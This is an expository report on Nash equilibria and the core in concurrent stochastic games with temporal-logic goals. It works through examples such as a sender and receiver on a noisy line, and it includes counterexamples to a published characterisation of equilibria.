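# Nash equilibrium and the core in stochastic games with temporal-logic goals

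## The game: simultaneous moves, chance and goals over infinite play

A concurrent stochastic game models several decision-makers who act simultaneously, round after round, in an environment that chance also affects. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953, and researchers have since used them to model cybersecurity, epidemics, auctions and road traffic. Computer scientists also use them to prove in advance how a system will behave. Many systems consist of programs that belong to different owners and pursue different goals. How such a system behaves depends on what the programs choose, so the proof has to start from an account of which choices are stable.

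A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, that no single player can profitably leave. The core consists of the sets of strategies that no group of players can profitably leave. *Rational Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Gutierrez, Hammond and colleagues, 2021) studies both for games in which each player wants a statement about the whole future to come true, such as "the data eventually arrive". The Nash equilibria and the core of the same game can differ.

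### Rounds, states and a noisy line

A game has finitely many states, and play begins in a fixed one. In every state, each player has at least one action. All players choose at once, without seeing what the others pick, and their combined choices (the joint action) determine the probability of each possible next state. The next state is drawn at random with these probabilities, and play continues this way forever. Each state also has labels, which are facts true in that state, such as "done" or "crash".

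In a small example from the 2021 paper, a sender and a receiver want to move n blocks of data over a noisy line. In each round, each player either communicates or idles. If both communicate, the next block arrives with probability q = 1 − p and is lost with probability p, where 0 < p < 1. The blocks must arrive without a gap, so play returns to the start if a block is lost or either player idles. The state is the number of blocks that have arrived in a row, from 0 to n. State n carries the label "done", and play never leaves it. Numerical illustrations in this report use n = 3 and p = 0.1.

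The model treats p as known exactly, which is a strong assumption for a noisy line. In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) call this assumption unrealistic for many real settings and analyse games in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in an interval.

### Strategies, and what is left once everyone has one

A player's strategy assigns a probability to each available action after every possible history of states. A pure strategy always puts probability 1 on a single action, while a randomised one can divide the probability among several. The players randomise independently of one another.

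The history contains states but not actions, so when play drops from state 2 to state 0, a receiver who communicated cannot tell whether the line lost the block or the sender sat idle. *Rational Verification with Quantitative Probabilistic Goals* (Hyland, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of game but lets strategies depend on past actions too, so the receiver can tell the two cases apart.

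Histories grow without limit, so it matters how much of them a strategy uses. Gutierrez and colleagues represent a strategy as a machine with internal memory states. Each round, the machine updates its memory based on the current game state, and the memory and game state together determine the action probabilities. A machine with one memory state is a memoryless strategy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current game state. "Communicate with probability one half" is memoryless. "Communicate in odd rounds, idle in even ones" needs two memory states, so it is a finite-memory strategy. "Communicate in round k with probability 2^(−k)" needs infinite memory, because the player must count the rounds forever.

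A strategy profile is one strategy for each player. Once the profile is fixed, only chance remains, and the play follows a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. Each state of the chain consists of the game state and every player's memory state. The probability of a joint action is the product of the probabilities with which the players choose their parts of it. Multiplying this by the game's probability of the next state and summing over all joint actions gives the probability of a step in the chain.

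If both players communicate with probability one half, play moves from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.225 and stays at 0 with probability 0.775. If instead the sender always communicates and the receiver does so only in odd rounds, the states of the chain are pairs such as (0 blocks, odd). From that pair, play moves to (1 block, even) with probability 0.9. The receiver then idles, so play returns to (0 blocks, odd) for certain, which means that it never reaches state 2 and three blocks never arrive.

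The chain also gives each finite beginning of a play a probability, the product of the probabilities of its steps. These products determine the probability of every set of infinite plays that the goals below can describe. In games without chance, such as those in *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023), a profile of pure strategies produces a single infinite play, and a goal either holds on it or does not.

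### Goals in temporal logic

The players' goals are formulas of linear temporal logic, LTL for short, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 as a language for specifying what programs should do. An LTL formula is true or false of one infinite play. It combines labels with the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬) and with four operators about time:

- X a, "next": a holds one round from now. X done is true at the moment when the last block is about to get through.
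- F a, "eventually": a holds now or in some later round. F done is the goal of both the sender and the receiver.
- G a, "always": a holds now and in every later round. G ¬crash is the requirement that a system never crashes.
- a U b, "until": b holds now or in some later round, and a holds in every round before that. The formula waiting U served is true of a customer who waits until service comes. It is false if service never comes.

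X and U are the only basic temporal operators. F a abbreviates "true U a", and G a abbreviates ¬F ¬a, since a holds at every step exactly when ¬a never holds.

Most interesting goals use nested formulas. For example, G(sent → F received) requires that every message sent eventually arrives. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) give goals of this form to servers that exchange messages over unreliable channels. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses "F breach and G ¬collision" in a pursuit game, where an intruder wants to break through without ever colliding. Plays in that game are finite, so "eventually" means before the episode ends, whereas F has no deadline on infinite plays.

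### Probability one, and who counts as a winner

Under a given profile, a formula φ may be true of some plays and false of others, so whether it holds is defined by probability, in one of two ways. The formula holds almost surely, written AS(φ), if its probability is 1. It holds with positive probability, written NZ(φ) for "non-zero", if its probability is above 0. Each condition can be defined using the other. NZ(φ) is equivalent to "not AS(¬φ)", because φ has positive probability exactly when ¬φ has probability below 1.

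A goal that holds almost surely can still fail on some plays. Even if the sender and the receiver always communicate, there are infinitely many plays on which the data never arrive, such as the one where the line loses every block. Together, these plays have probability 0.

The winners of a profile are the players whose goals hold with probability 1 under it, and all other players are losers. In the sender–receiver game both players have the same goal, so they win or lose together. A player gains nothing by raising the probability of their goal from 0 to 0.99, because they are a loser in both cases. Hyland and colleagues instead let players maximise the probability itself.

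### How long the data take

If both players always communicate, then from state 0 they have probability q^n of getting all n blocks through in a row. Each failure returns them to state 0, where they have the same chance as before, so the probability that the first m attempts all fail is (1 − q^n)^m, which shrinks to 0 as m grows. Hence AS(F done) holds, and both players win.

The expected number of rounds takes a little more work. Write E(i) for the expected number of further rounds from state i. Then E(n) = 0, and for every earlier state

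E(i) = 1 + q · E(i+1) + p · E(0),

since one round passes and play then either advances or falls back. Substituting each equation into the one before gives E(0) = S + p · S · E(0), where S = 1 + q + … + q^(n−1). Because p · S = 1 − q^n, this simplifies to

E(0) = (1 − q^n) / (p q^n).

For n = 3 and p = 0.1 that is 0.271 / 0.0729, or about 3.7 rounds.

The same formula can be derived another way. *Performance Limits of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction Schemes* (2026) treats the same run-of-successes problem and gives a short proof that the number of failures before n successes in a row follows a geometric distribution with parameter q^n. Its mean is (1 − q^n)/q^n, here about 0.37 lost blocks. The line loses a block in a fraction p of the rounds, so dividing by p gives the expected number of rounds. Mane (2023), in *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k*, derives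 the same mean and also the variance, which here is about 2.1, a standard deviation of roughly one and a half rounds.

The probability that the data are through is 0.729 after three rounds, 0.948 after six and 0.995 after ten. It reaches 1 only over infinite play.

AS does not measure delay either. With ten blocks and a line that loses half of them, the expected wait is 2,046 rounds, but the goal still holds almost surely. Both players also still win if each communicates with probability one half. The chance of progress per round then falls from 0.9 to 0.225, and substituting 0.225 for q and 0.775 for p gives an expected wait of about 112 rounds.

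### When a positive chance in every round is not enough

More generally, Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) remark that a profile satisfies both goals if both players communicate with positive probability in every state before "done". This is true for memoryless strategies. There are only n states before "done", so the smallest probability of progress, r, is positive. From any of these states, the next n rounds complete the transfer with probability at least r^n. The probability that the transfer is incomplete after mn rounds is therefore at most (1 − r^n)^m, which goes to 0 as m grows.

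The argument relies only on that smallest positive number. Finite-memory strategies also have one, since a finite machine uses only finitely many probabilities. The finite-precision strategies in *Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (Chatterjee, 2011) have one too, because their probabilities are fractions with a bounded denominator.

However, the definitions in the 2021 paper allow infinite memory, and the rule can fail for strategies that use it. If each player communicates in round k with probability 2^(−k), both do so with probability 4^(−k), which is positive in every round. These probabilities add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so the probability that the two players ever communicate in the same round is at most 1/3. With probability at least 2/3, not even one block gets through, however good the line is.

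With three blocks, success is much less likely. Both players must communicate in rounds k, k+1 and k+2, and the line must hold each time, which has probability q³ · 4^(−(3k+3)). Summed over all k, this gives q³/4032, which is less than 1 in 5,500 for p = 0.1. F done has positive probability, so NZ(F done) holds, but AS(F done) fails and both players are losers.

Whether the transfer almost surely finishes depends on how fast the chance of progress shrinks. Suppose the receiver always communicates and the sender communicates in round k with probability 1/k. The chance of progress again falls towards 0, but slowly. If the transfer is a single block, the probability that it has not arrived by round K is the product of the factors (1 − q/k) for k up to K. That product goes to 0 because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the block arrives almost surely.

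If the transfer consists of three blocks, the chance of getting them through in rounds k, k+1 and k+2 is q³/(k(k+1)(k+2)). Over all k, these chances add up to q³/4, about 0.18 for p = 0.1. So the two strategies that deliver one block with certainty will probably never deliver three.

In a finite Markov chain, whether an LTL formula has probability 1 depends only on which steps are possible, not on how likely they are. This is why it didn't matter above whether the line loses a tenth of the blocks or half of them, and why uncertainty about p matters less for AS than for finer questions. An infinite-memory strategy can make the chain infinite, and then the sizes of the probabilities matter too. Chatterjee describes strategies that draw ever finer probabilities forever as "not implementable in practice", but as long as the definitions admit them, the claim that only the possible steps matter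 needs an extra condition, such as finite memory.

### Which futures to expect

Delivery is certain under some profiles of this game and impossible under others. Model checking, the standard automated test of whether a system satisfies a formula, covers everything the system could do, so it would show only that delivery is possible but not guaranteed. The usual stricter approach treats all other players as enemies, which can be far too pessimistic. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that would be best left locked in a garage if all other drivers were conspiring to kill the passenger.

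*Rational Verification* (Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2016) presents rational verification as a counterpart to model checking that considers only stable play. The task is to decide, given a game and an LTL formula, whether the formula holds in some stable profile and whether it holds in all of them. In games with chance, "holds" means holds almost surely.

The restriction can reveal behaviour that no rule of the system mentions. Wooldridge and colleagues give the example of eBay auctions, where a fixed deadline and the bidders' interests lead people to bid at the last moment. An analysis that ignored what bidders want would give no reason to expect this. For the sender and the receiver, the formula to test is F done, and the answer depends on whether they can change their strategies only one at a time or also together.

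## Stable against one player, not against two: the two definitions compared

Suppose the sender and the receiver both idle in every round. The data never arrive, so both lose. Neither can change this alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not in the core because they could change it together.

### Three kinds of stability

W(σ) and L(σ) are the sets of winners and losers of a profile σ. If τ is a joint strategy for some players and ρ is one for all the others, then (τ, ρ) is the profile that combines them. A coalition C is any non-empty set of players, including a single player or all of them. σ(−i) denotes the strategies in σ of everyone except player i, and σ(−C) denotes those of everyone outside C.

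A profile σ is stable if nobody can make a successful switch, and the three concepts differ in what a successful switch is:

| Concept | Who switches | When the switch succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | one player i in L(σ), to a strategy τ | i is in W(τ, σ(−i)) |
| Strong Nash equilibrium | a coalition C inside L(σ), to a joint strategy τ | all of C is in W(τ, σ(−C)) |
| Core | a coalition C inside L(σ), to a joint strategy τ | all of C is in W(τ, ρ) for every joint strategy ρ of the other players |

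A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no losing player has a strategy that would win against what the others are playing now. It is in the core if no coalition of losing players has a joint strategy that wins for every member, whatever the others do. Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) call a coalition with such a joint strategy "fulfilled".

A single player's deviation has to meet a stricter condition under the core than under Nash equilibrium, because it must win against every reply from the other players and not only against their current strategies. But an outcome in the core must also withstand deviations by groups, while a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand deviations by individuals. So neither set contains the other.

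In all three cases, only losers deviate. A winner has nothing to gain, so a coalition that includes one cannot deviate, even if the winner would lose nothing by helping. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) note that their Nash condition is the usual one for players who receive one payoff for winning and a lower one for not winning.

### Where the concepts come from

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) considered games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies. He defined an equilibrium point as a "self-countering" profile, in which each player's strategy earns the highest expected payoff available against the others' strategies. He proved that such a point always exists if players may randomise.

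Nash's proof does not transfer directly to games with temporal-logic goals. It relies on payoffs that change continuously with the players' probabilities, but a player with an almost-sure goal loses if the goal is met with probability 0.999 and wins only if the probability is 1. The proof also assumes that each player has finitely many pure strategies, and players with unlimited memory have infinitely many.

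Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed the idea of the core in 1881, and game theorists reinvented it in the 1950s. According to Aumann's *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (1961), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used the core before Donald Gillies became the first to define it explicitly. HET Website's short profile *Lloyd S. Shapley* credits the core to both Shapley and Gillies and dates it to 1953.

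Gillies's definition covers games in which players can pay one another, so the members of a coalition can divide the total they secure however they like. Players with temporal-logic goals can't do this, because a player whose goal is met cannot give away part of the win. Aumann extended the core to games without payments. He started from the general idea of an undominated outcome, meaning that no group both prefers another outcome and can bring it about. He observed that Nash equilibrium also fits this idea if only one player at a time may switch while the others keep their strategies.

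The definition of the core depends on what it means for a coalition to be able to bring about a result. The definition used for these games takes its condition from one of Aumann's two versions, which requires that the coalition can guarantee the result whatever the other players do. Gutierrez and colleagues justify this condition on the grounds that players who can make agreements will react when a group deviates against them.

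Aumann also introduced the strong equilibrium, in *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games* (1959, reprinted in 2025). He restated the definition in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) as the condition that no coalition can raise every member's payoff while the remaining players play as before. He mentions that R. Farquharson had published a related definition in 1955.

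### Idling as an equilibrium

When both players always idle, both lose, and neither can win by switching strategies alone, because play never leaves state 0 while the other player idles. This profile is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if both switch to always communicating, the data arrive almost surely, and there are no other players who could interfere. The pair is therefore a fulfilled coalition, so the profile is not in the core.

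The data can fail to arrive in equilibrium even if the players don't idle all the time. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) note that it is enough for each player to idle for certain in one of the states before "done", and the two states can differ. Suppose three blocks are needed, the sender idles only in state 0 and the receiver idles only in state 2. If the sender switches to always communicating, play can reach state 2, but there the receiver idles and play falls back to 0. If the receiver switches instead, play never leaves state 0. So this is also an equilibrium in which the data never arrive.

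A profile is not a Nash equilibrium if a losing player could win by changing only their own strategy. For example, if the sender always idles and the receiver always communicates, the sender can win by switching to communicating.

An odder equilibrium is the infinite-memory profile in which each player communicates in round k with probability 2^(−k), and three blocks get through with probability below 1 in 5,500. If the sender switches to always communicating, the receiver still has to communicate in three consecutive rounds k, k+1 and k+2, which has probability 2^(−(3k+3)). Over all k these probabilities add up to 1/56. The line must also work in all three rounds, which has probability 0.729, so the transfer succeeds with probability at most 0.729/56, about 1.3%. This is roughly seventy times the original chance, but the sender is still a loser. No other strategy does better for the sender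 than always communicating, and the receiver is in the same position, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is not in the core, because the two players could both win by switching together.

The core of this game consists exactly of the profiles under which the data arrive almost surely. The two players have the same goal, so if either loses, both do, and they then form a fulfilled coalition of losers. F done therefore holds almost surely in every core profile, whereas it holds almost surely in some Nash equilibria and fails in others.

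The players must be able to agree on a joint switch. *Concurrent Stochastic Lossy Channel Games* (Stan, Najib and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition of the core to games with infinitely many states, and assumes that an outside mechanism, such as a contract, makes agreements binding. The sender and the receiver would only need to talk, because once both have agreed to communicate, neither gains by breaking the agreement.

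Some communication systems have no bad equilibria. In the 2021 paper's game, each server's goal is for all its messages to arrive. A server that gets no result can resend the message, and a recipient with a full inbox has to take a message out. Each server can therefore achieve its goal on its own, and Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that all the goals hold almost surely in every Nash equilibrium.

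### A Pareto-optimal equilibrium outside the core

The core excludes equilibria like the idle profile, in which neither player wins although both could. It also excludes other equilibria, as the following game shows.

There are three players and three states: start, left and right. In the start state, players 1 and 2 each choose "left" or "right", and player 3 has no choice to make. Play moves to the left state if both choose left and to the right state otherwise, then stays there forever. Players 1 and 2 have the goal F left, and player 3 has the goal F right.

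Suppose players 1 and 2 both choose right. Player 3 wins and the other two lose. If either player 1 or player 2 alone switches to left, play still goes right, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

The profile is also Pareto-optimal, even in the strong sense that no other profile makes some player better off and nobody worse off. Player 1 or player 2 can win only if play goes left with probability 1, and then player 3 loses.

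Nevertheless, the profile is not in the core. Players 1 and 2, who both lose under it, can get what they want at player 3's expense by both choosing left, and player 3 cannot stop them. The profile would be outside the core even if a hundred other players lost as a result of the switch, because the definition does not require a coalition's gains to outweigh everyone else's losses.

With randomised strategies, if player 1 chooses left with probability a and player 2 does so with probability b, play goes left with probability ab.

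- If a = b = 1, players 1 and 2 win. This is a Nash equilibrium and the only profile in the core.
- If exactly one of the two probabilities is 1, the player with the lower one can raise it to 1 and win, so the profile is not a Nash equilibrium.
- If both are below 1, neither player can make the left state certain alone, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is not in the core.

When a = b = 1/2, play goes left with probability 1/4. Nobody wins, not even player 3, but the profile is still an equilibrium.

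### A core profile that is not an equilibrium

In the games so far, the core was smaller than the set of Nash equilibria. It can also be larger, because a deviation rules a profile out of the core only if the deviating players gain whatever the others do. A profile can therefore be in the core even if one player would gain by deviating while the others keep their strategies.

Player 1 first chooses whether to open or shut a gate. If the gate is shut, play moves to a dead end and stays there. If it is open, play moves to a room where player 2 chooses whether to take a prize. Taking it leads to a state labelled "prize", and leaving it leads to the dead end. Player 2 has the goal F prize. Player 1 has the goal "true", which holds on every play, so player 1 always wins.

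In the profile where player 1 opens the gate and player 2 leaves the prize, player 2 loses but could win by taking the prize, since the gate is open. The profile is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

It is in the core, though. Player 2 is the only loser, so the only coalition that could deviate is player 2 alone. To deviate, player 2 would need a strategy that wins whatever player 1 does, and no strategy wins if player 1 shuts the gate.

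This verdict is strange because the gate is already open when player 2 makes the mistake, and player 1 can do nothing about it. The definition compares complete strategies from the start of play, so player 1 would have to reply by shutting the gate before player 2 had done anything that player 1 could see. The verdict makes sense if player 2 has to announce the new strategy before the game begins, but much less sense if player 2 can change their mind in the room.

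The example also depends on player 1's indifference. If player 1 had the goal F prize as well, both players would lose when player 2 leaves the prize. They could then open the gate and take the prize together, so the profile would no longer be in the core.

Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) give a simultaneous version in which both players care about the outcome. Each player chooses a or b once. If both choose a, player 1 wins. If player 1 chooses a and player 2 chooses b, player 2 wins. If player 1 chooses b, nobody wins. The profile (a, a) is in the core because, if player 2 switched to b, player 1 could also switch to b, and nobody would win. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 gains by playing b if player 1 sticks to a.

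In that game, neither player can win if the other chooses b, and the two cannot both win. There is therefore no fulfilled coalition, so every profile is in the core. Of the four pure profiles, however, only (a, b) and (b, b) are Nash equilibria.

### Every strong Nash equilibrium lies in both sets

A strong Nash equilibrium must be stable against any switch that would break a Nash equilibrium or remove a profile from the core, so it is both a Nash equilibrium and in the core. Both inclusions have short proofs.

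A single player is a coalition of one, so if no coalition of losers can win against the others' current strategies, no single loser can either, and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

Every strong Nash equilibrium is in the core. Suppose a profile σ is not in the core. Then some coalition C of losers has a joint strategy τ that makes all its members win, whatever the other players do. In particular, all of C wins in (τ, σ(−C)), where the other players keep their strategies from σ, so σ is not a strong Nash equilibrium.

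The converse fails because a profile can be a Nash equilibrium and in the core without being a strong Nash equilibrium. Suppose player 3 can block the move left in the left–right game, so that play goes left only if players 1 and 2 both choose left and player 3 does not block it. The profile in which players 1 and 2 choose right and player 3 does not block left is then a counterexample.

- It is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player 1 nor player 2 can take play left alone, and player 3 already wins.
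- It is in the core, since players 1 and 2 can't guarantee reaching the left state. Player 3 could put the bar on.
- It is not a strong Nash equilibrium, since players 1 and 2 would win by both choosing left if player 3 left the bar off.

A strategy profile can be a Nash equilibrium and lie in the core without being a strong Nash equilibrium, which must also withstand deviations by groups that assume the other players will not respond. According to Stan and colleagues, the main difference between the core and strong equilibrium is that only the core assumes players can make binding agreements. Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium is an intermediate concept for players who can talk without limit before the game but cannot commit to anything.

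### Two non-empty sets with nothing in common

A game can have Nash equilibria and a non-empty core even if no Nash equilibrium is in the core. Such a game has no strong Nash equilibrium, because every strong Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium and is in the core.

Four players use only pure strategies in the following game. First, players 1 and 2 each choose whether to enter a room or stay outside. If both choose to enter, play moves to the room. Otherwise play moves to a dead end, where everyone loses. In the room, players 3 and 4 play matching pennies, in which each chooses heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. Player 3 wins if the coins match, and player 4 wins if they differ. Players 1 and 2 win as soon as play reaches the room.

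Each player makes a single choice, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pure profiles. They fall into three groups.

In four profiles, players 1 and 2 both enter. They win, and so does either player 3 or player 4. The loser could win by turning over their own coin, so none of these profiles is a Nash equilibrium. All four profiles are in the core, because the only loser, say player 4, cannot guarantee a win alone. Player 3 might turn over their coin as well.

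In another four, players 1 and 2 both stay outside and everyone loses. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can open the room by switching alone, and players 3 and 4 cannot change the outcome because their choices take effect only inside the room. These four are therefore Nash equilibria, but they are not in the core, because players 1 and 2 can enter together and win.

In the last eight strategy profiles, only one of players 1 and 2 enters. The other could win by entering, so these profiles are not Nash equilibria. They are not in the core either, since both players lose but could win together.

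So the game has four equilibria and four core profiles, with no overlap. The players stay out of the room in every equilibrium, because anyone who loses at matching pennies wants to change their coin. Play reaches the room in every core profile, because players 1 and 2 can take it there together.

### Randomising in the room

If the players can randomise, players 1 and 2 can enter while players 3 and 4 each choose heads with probability 1/2. The coins match with probability 1/2, so neither player 3 nor player 4 wins with probability 1, and both are losers.

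If player 3 switches to any other strategy, the coins still match with probability 1/2. Player 4 is in the same position, and players 1 and 2 already win, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is also in the core. Only players 3 and 4 lose, and neither can guarantee a win alone. They cannot both win, because the coins either match or differ. For the same reasons, the profile is a strong Nash equilibrium.

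Heads and tails don't have to be equally likely. Suppose both players choose heads with probability 0.99, so the coins match about 98% of the time. Player 4 could raise their chance of winning from about 2% to 99% by always choosing tails, but would still be a loser because that chance is below 1. The profile is therefore an equilibrium, and any probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 would also work. If the players wanted to maximise their chance of winning, as in ordinary matching pennies, only one half each would work.

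This is not a lucky feature of the pennies. In any game that is decided after a fixed number of rounds, players with almost-sure goals who may randomise have a profile that lies in both sets, and there is a simple procedure for finding one:

1. Let every player choose uniformly at random among all available actions, at every point in the game.
2. If some coalition of losers has a joint strategy that makes all its members win against the others' present strategies, switch the coalition to it.
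3. Repeat step 2 until no such coalition is left.

A player who wins at some step keeps winning. In a game of this kind, a player wins almost surely only if they win in every course of play that has positive probability. The players who switch were losers and had not switched before, so until then they gave every action a positive probability. Their switch therefore cannot make any new course of play possible. The number of losers falls with every switch, so the procedure ends after at most as many switches as there are players. The final profile is a strong Nash equilibrium, so it is both a Nash equilibrium and in the core.

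In the game with the room, the procedure needs one switch, in which players 1 and 2 change from randomising to entering for certain while players 3 and 4 keep randomising.

The argument fails for infinite play. A player with the goal F a may win only because another player randomises forever and so is certain to choose the right action eventually. If that other player switches to a strategy that never chooses the action, the goal is not met. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) left open whether every stochastic game with LTL goals has a Nash equilibrium, although the core is never empty.

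The argument also depends on almost-sure goals. Aumann (1960) uses a small game with numerical payoffs to show that some games have stable outcomes only if players randomise. Player 1 can end the game at once, with payoffs of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2, written (2, 1). Otherwise player 2 chooses between (6, 0) and (0, 6). If player 1 continues and player 2 tosses a fair coin, the expected payoffs are (3, 3). This profile is in the core because player 1 alone can guarantee only 2, player 2 alone can guarantee only 1, and the two together cannot both get more than 3, since the payoffs never add up to more than 6.

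It is not a Nash equilibrium, because player 2 would rather choose (0, 6) for certain than toss the coin. Choosing (0, 6) is player 2's best response whenever player 1 continues with positive probability. Player 1 would then get 0 by continuing and 2 by stopping, so in every Nash equilibrium player 1 stops and the payoffs are (2, 1). That outcome is not in the core, because both players prefer (3, 3) and can reach it together. So with expected payoffs, the Nash equilibria and the core can be disjoint even in a two-player game where both players can randomise.

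## How an equilibrium is held together: punishing a single deviator

Some equilibria hold because no single player can change the outcome, as when the sender and the receiver both idle. Others hold only because the remaining players would punish a deviator.

Suppose player j can either stop, which ends the game with a loss for j, or knock at a door. After a knock, j wins if player k opens the door and loses if k keeps it shut. Player k's goal is "true", so k always wins. A profile in which j stops is a Nash equilibrium if k's strategy is to keep the door shut, because j gains nothing by knocking. It is not an equilibrium if k's strategy is to open the door, because j would win by knocking. Play is the same under both profiles, which differ only in what k would do if j knocked.

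### Follow the plan, then punish

Many equilibria work like the first of these profiles. All players follow an agreed plan, and if one of them deviates, the others punish that player for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this a grim-trigger strategy.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, build such strategies for games without chance. Each player's memory holds the current game state, the current place in the plan, and the name of the player being punished, if any. While no one is being punished, each player makes the planned move. If a losing player j makes a different move while everyone else follows the plan, the others permanently record j's name and switch to a joint strategy against j. The strategies have no sensible response to two players leaving the plan at once, and need none, because a Nash equilibrium only has to withstand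 one deviator.

A threat can hold a Nash equilibrium together even if carrying it out would hurt the punishers. Suppose k wins only if the door opens, so that keeping it shut hurts k as well as j. The profile in which j stops, and k would keep the door shut if j knocked, is still a Nash equilibrium because k never gets to move. Alluwaym, Main and Schewe (2026), in *Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games*, discuss a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. This profile is not subgame-perfect, since k would rather open the door once j has knocked. It is not in the core either, because j and k could agree that j knocks and k opens the door.

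### Where the others can punish

A punishing strategy against j from a state s is a joint strategy for all the other players under which j's goal has probability below 1 when play starts in s, whatever j does. If such a strategy exists, s is a punishing state for j, and Pun(j) is the set of all these states. The other players only have to make j's goal fail with some positive probability, however small.

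Whether the others can punish j may depend on what has already happened. For example, if a customer's goal is F served, nobody can punish the customer after they have been served. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) therefore add to each game state a record of how far every player's goal has progressed, which an automaton updates during play. In the enlarged game, whether the others can punish j depends only on the current state. From here on, "state" includes this record.

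To find Pun(j), they merge all players except j into a single opponent and solve the resulting two-player game. They rely on Luca de Alfaro and Thomas Henzinger's 2000 theorem that, from every state, either j has a strategy that wins against everything the opponent can do, or the opponent has a strategy (possibly with infinite memory) that keeps j from winning, whatever j does.

However, the merged opponent can toss one coin in secret and base several players' moves on the result, whereas separate players randomise independently. The following game shows that this advantage can matter.

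In every round, j, k and l each choose heads or tails at the same time. If k and l disagree, the game ends. If they agree, play continues, and j scores a miss if j chose the other side. Player j's goal is F G ¬miss, which means the misses eventually stop. If the game ends, there are no further misses and j wins.

A merged opponent can punish j by choosing, in every round, heads for both k and l or tails for both, each with probability 1/2. The game then never ends, and j almost surely misses infinitely often.

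Now suppose that k and l randomise separately and that, after some history, k chooses heads with probability x and l with probability y. They disagree with probability d = x(1 − y) + y(1 − x). They both choose heads with probability xy and both choose tails with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). If j bets on the likelier of these two results, the probability of a miss is the smaller of the two probabilities, which is at most the square root of their product. That square root is also the geometric mean of x(1 − y) and y(1 − x), so it is at most their arithmetic mean, d/2.

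Since k and l can disagree only once, the probabilities that they disagree in round 1, round 2 and so on add up to at most 1. The expected number of misses is therefore at most 1/2, so the misses almost surely stop and j wins, whatever strategies k and l use.

The two-player game can therefore overstate Pun(j) when j has two or more opponents. In *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) list the lack of a shared coin among the obstacles specific to simultaneous moves. They study "stopping" games, in which play almost surely reaches a final state whatever the players do. The obstacle disappears if j's goal is to reach one of a given set of final states. The punishers then only need a positive probability of ending outside that set, and if each punisher randomises over all actions in every round, every final state that a shared coin could produce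 has positive probability.

### Why one weak step is enough

Suppose j loses under a plan in a game without chance. Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) call the plan punishing-secure for j if, at every step, every move open to j leads to a state in Pun(j) when the others make their planned moves.

The condition has to hold in every round because j can choose when to leave the plan. If the others can punish j in the first nine rounds but not in the tenth, j follows the plan for nine rounds, leaves it in the tenth and wins from there. If the condition holds throughout, the others can follow the plan until j leaves it, and then punish j.

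Gutierrez and colleagues extend this to games with chance in their Proposition 2, where they state that a profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the Markov chain it produces is punishing-secure for every loser. The door game shows that this cannot be true of individual profiles. Under both of its profiles, j stops and k could keep the door shut if j knocked, so the condition holds along both. But only one is an equilibrium, because under the other k follows the plan and would not punish j for knocking.

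The proof takes a chain that meets the condition and adds punishments to obtain an equilibrium with the same outcome. Proposition 2 is therefore best read as describing the outcomes that some equilibrium sustains. The 2020 paper states its version for games without chance this way, as a condition on a sequence of joint moves.

Even on this reading, the condition is too strong for games with chance. Suppose a game has one player, j, who has no choices and wins if a coin lands heads and loses if it lands tails. The only profile is an equilibrium because j has no other strategy. But heads leads to a state where j has won and nobody can punish j, so the chain is not punishing-secure. The proof infers that j wins with probability 1 from a positive probability that j escapes punishment, and that step fails here.

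When players see each other's moves, a correct test treats player j's situation as a one-player game. In each round, j either makes a planned move or deviates from the plan.

- If j leaves the plan and arrives in a state outside Pun(j), count this as a win for j.
- If j leaves the plan and arrives in a state in Pun(j), count this as a loss.
- If j never leaves the plan, j wins if the goal holds on the resulting play.

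Some equilibrium sustains the plan if and only if no loser can win this game with probability 1. A single unavoidable continuation in which j loses is enough to deter j. The original condition is sufficient if moves are visible and no loser randomises under the plan, but even then it is not necessary. This affects the algorithm in the 2021 paper, which searches only among plans that meet the condition.

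Henzinger and Thejaswini use the weaker requirement. Some of their players are "pessimists", who judge a profile by the worst payoff that has positive probability. If the payoffs are 0 and 1, a pessimist wants to win almost surely. For every action that the plan allows a pessimist, the construction tracks one continuation in which that player still cannot do better.

The equilibria can also include plans in which j randomises. If the plan is for j to toss a coin to choose between two actions, and j instead picks one on purpose, the others see only a planned move, so they punish j only for actions that have probability 0 under the plan. The plan itself must therefore leave j nothing to gain from choosing freely among the planned actions, which is why the one-player test lets j pick any of them.

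The condition in Proposition 2 does not ensure this. Suppose the plan tells j to toss a coin in every round to choose the next state, a or b, and j's goal is for b to eventually stop coming up. Player k could end the game with a loss for j in any round, but never does so under the plan. Every state is then punishing for j, so the plan is punishing-secure. Player j loses by tossing the coin but wins by always choosing a, and k sees only moves that the plan allows.

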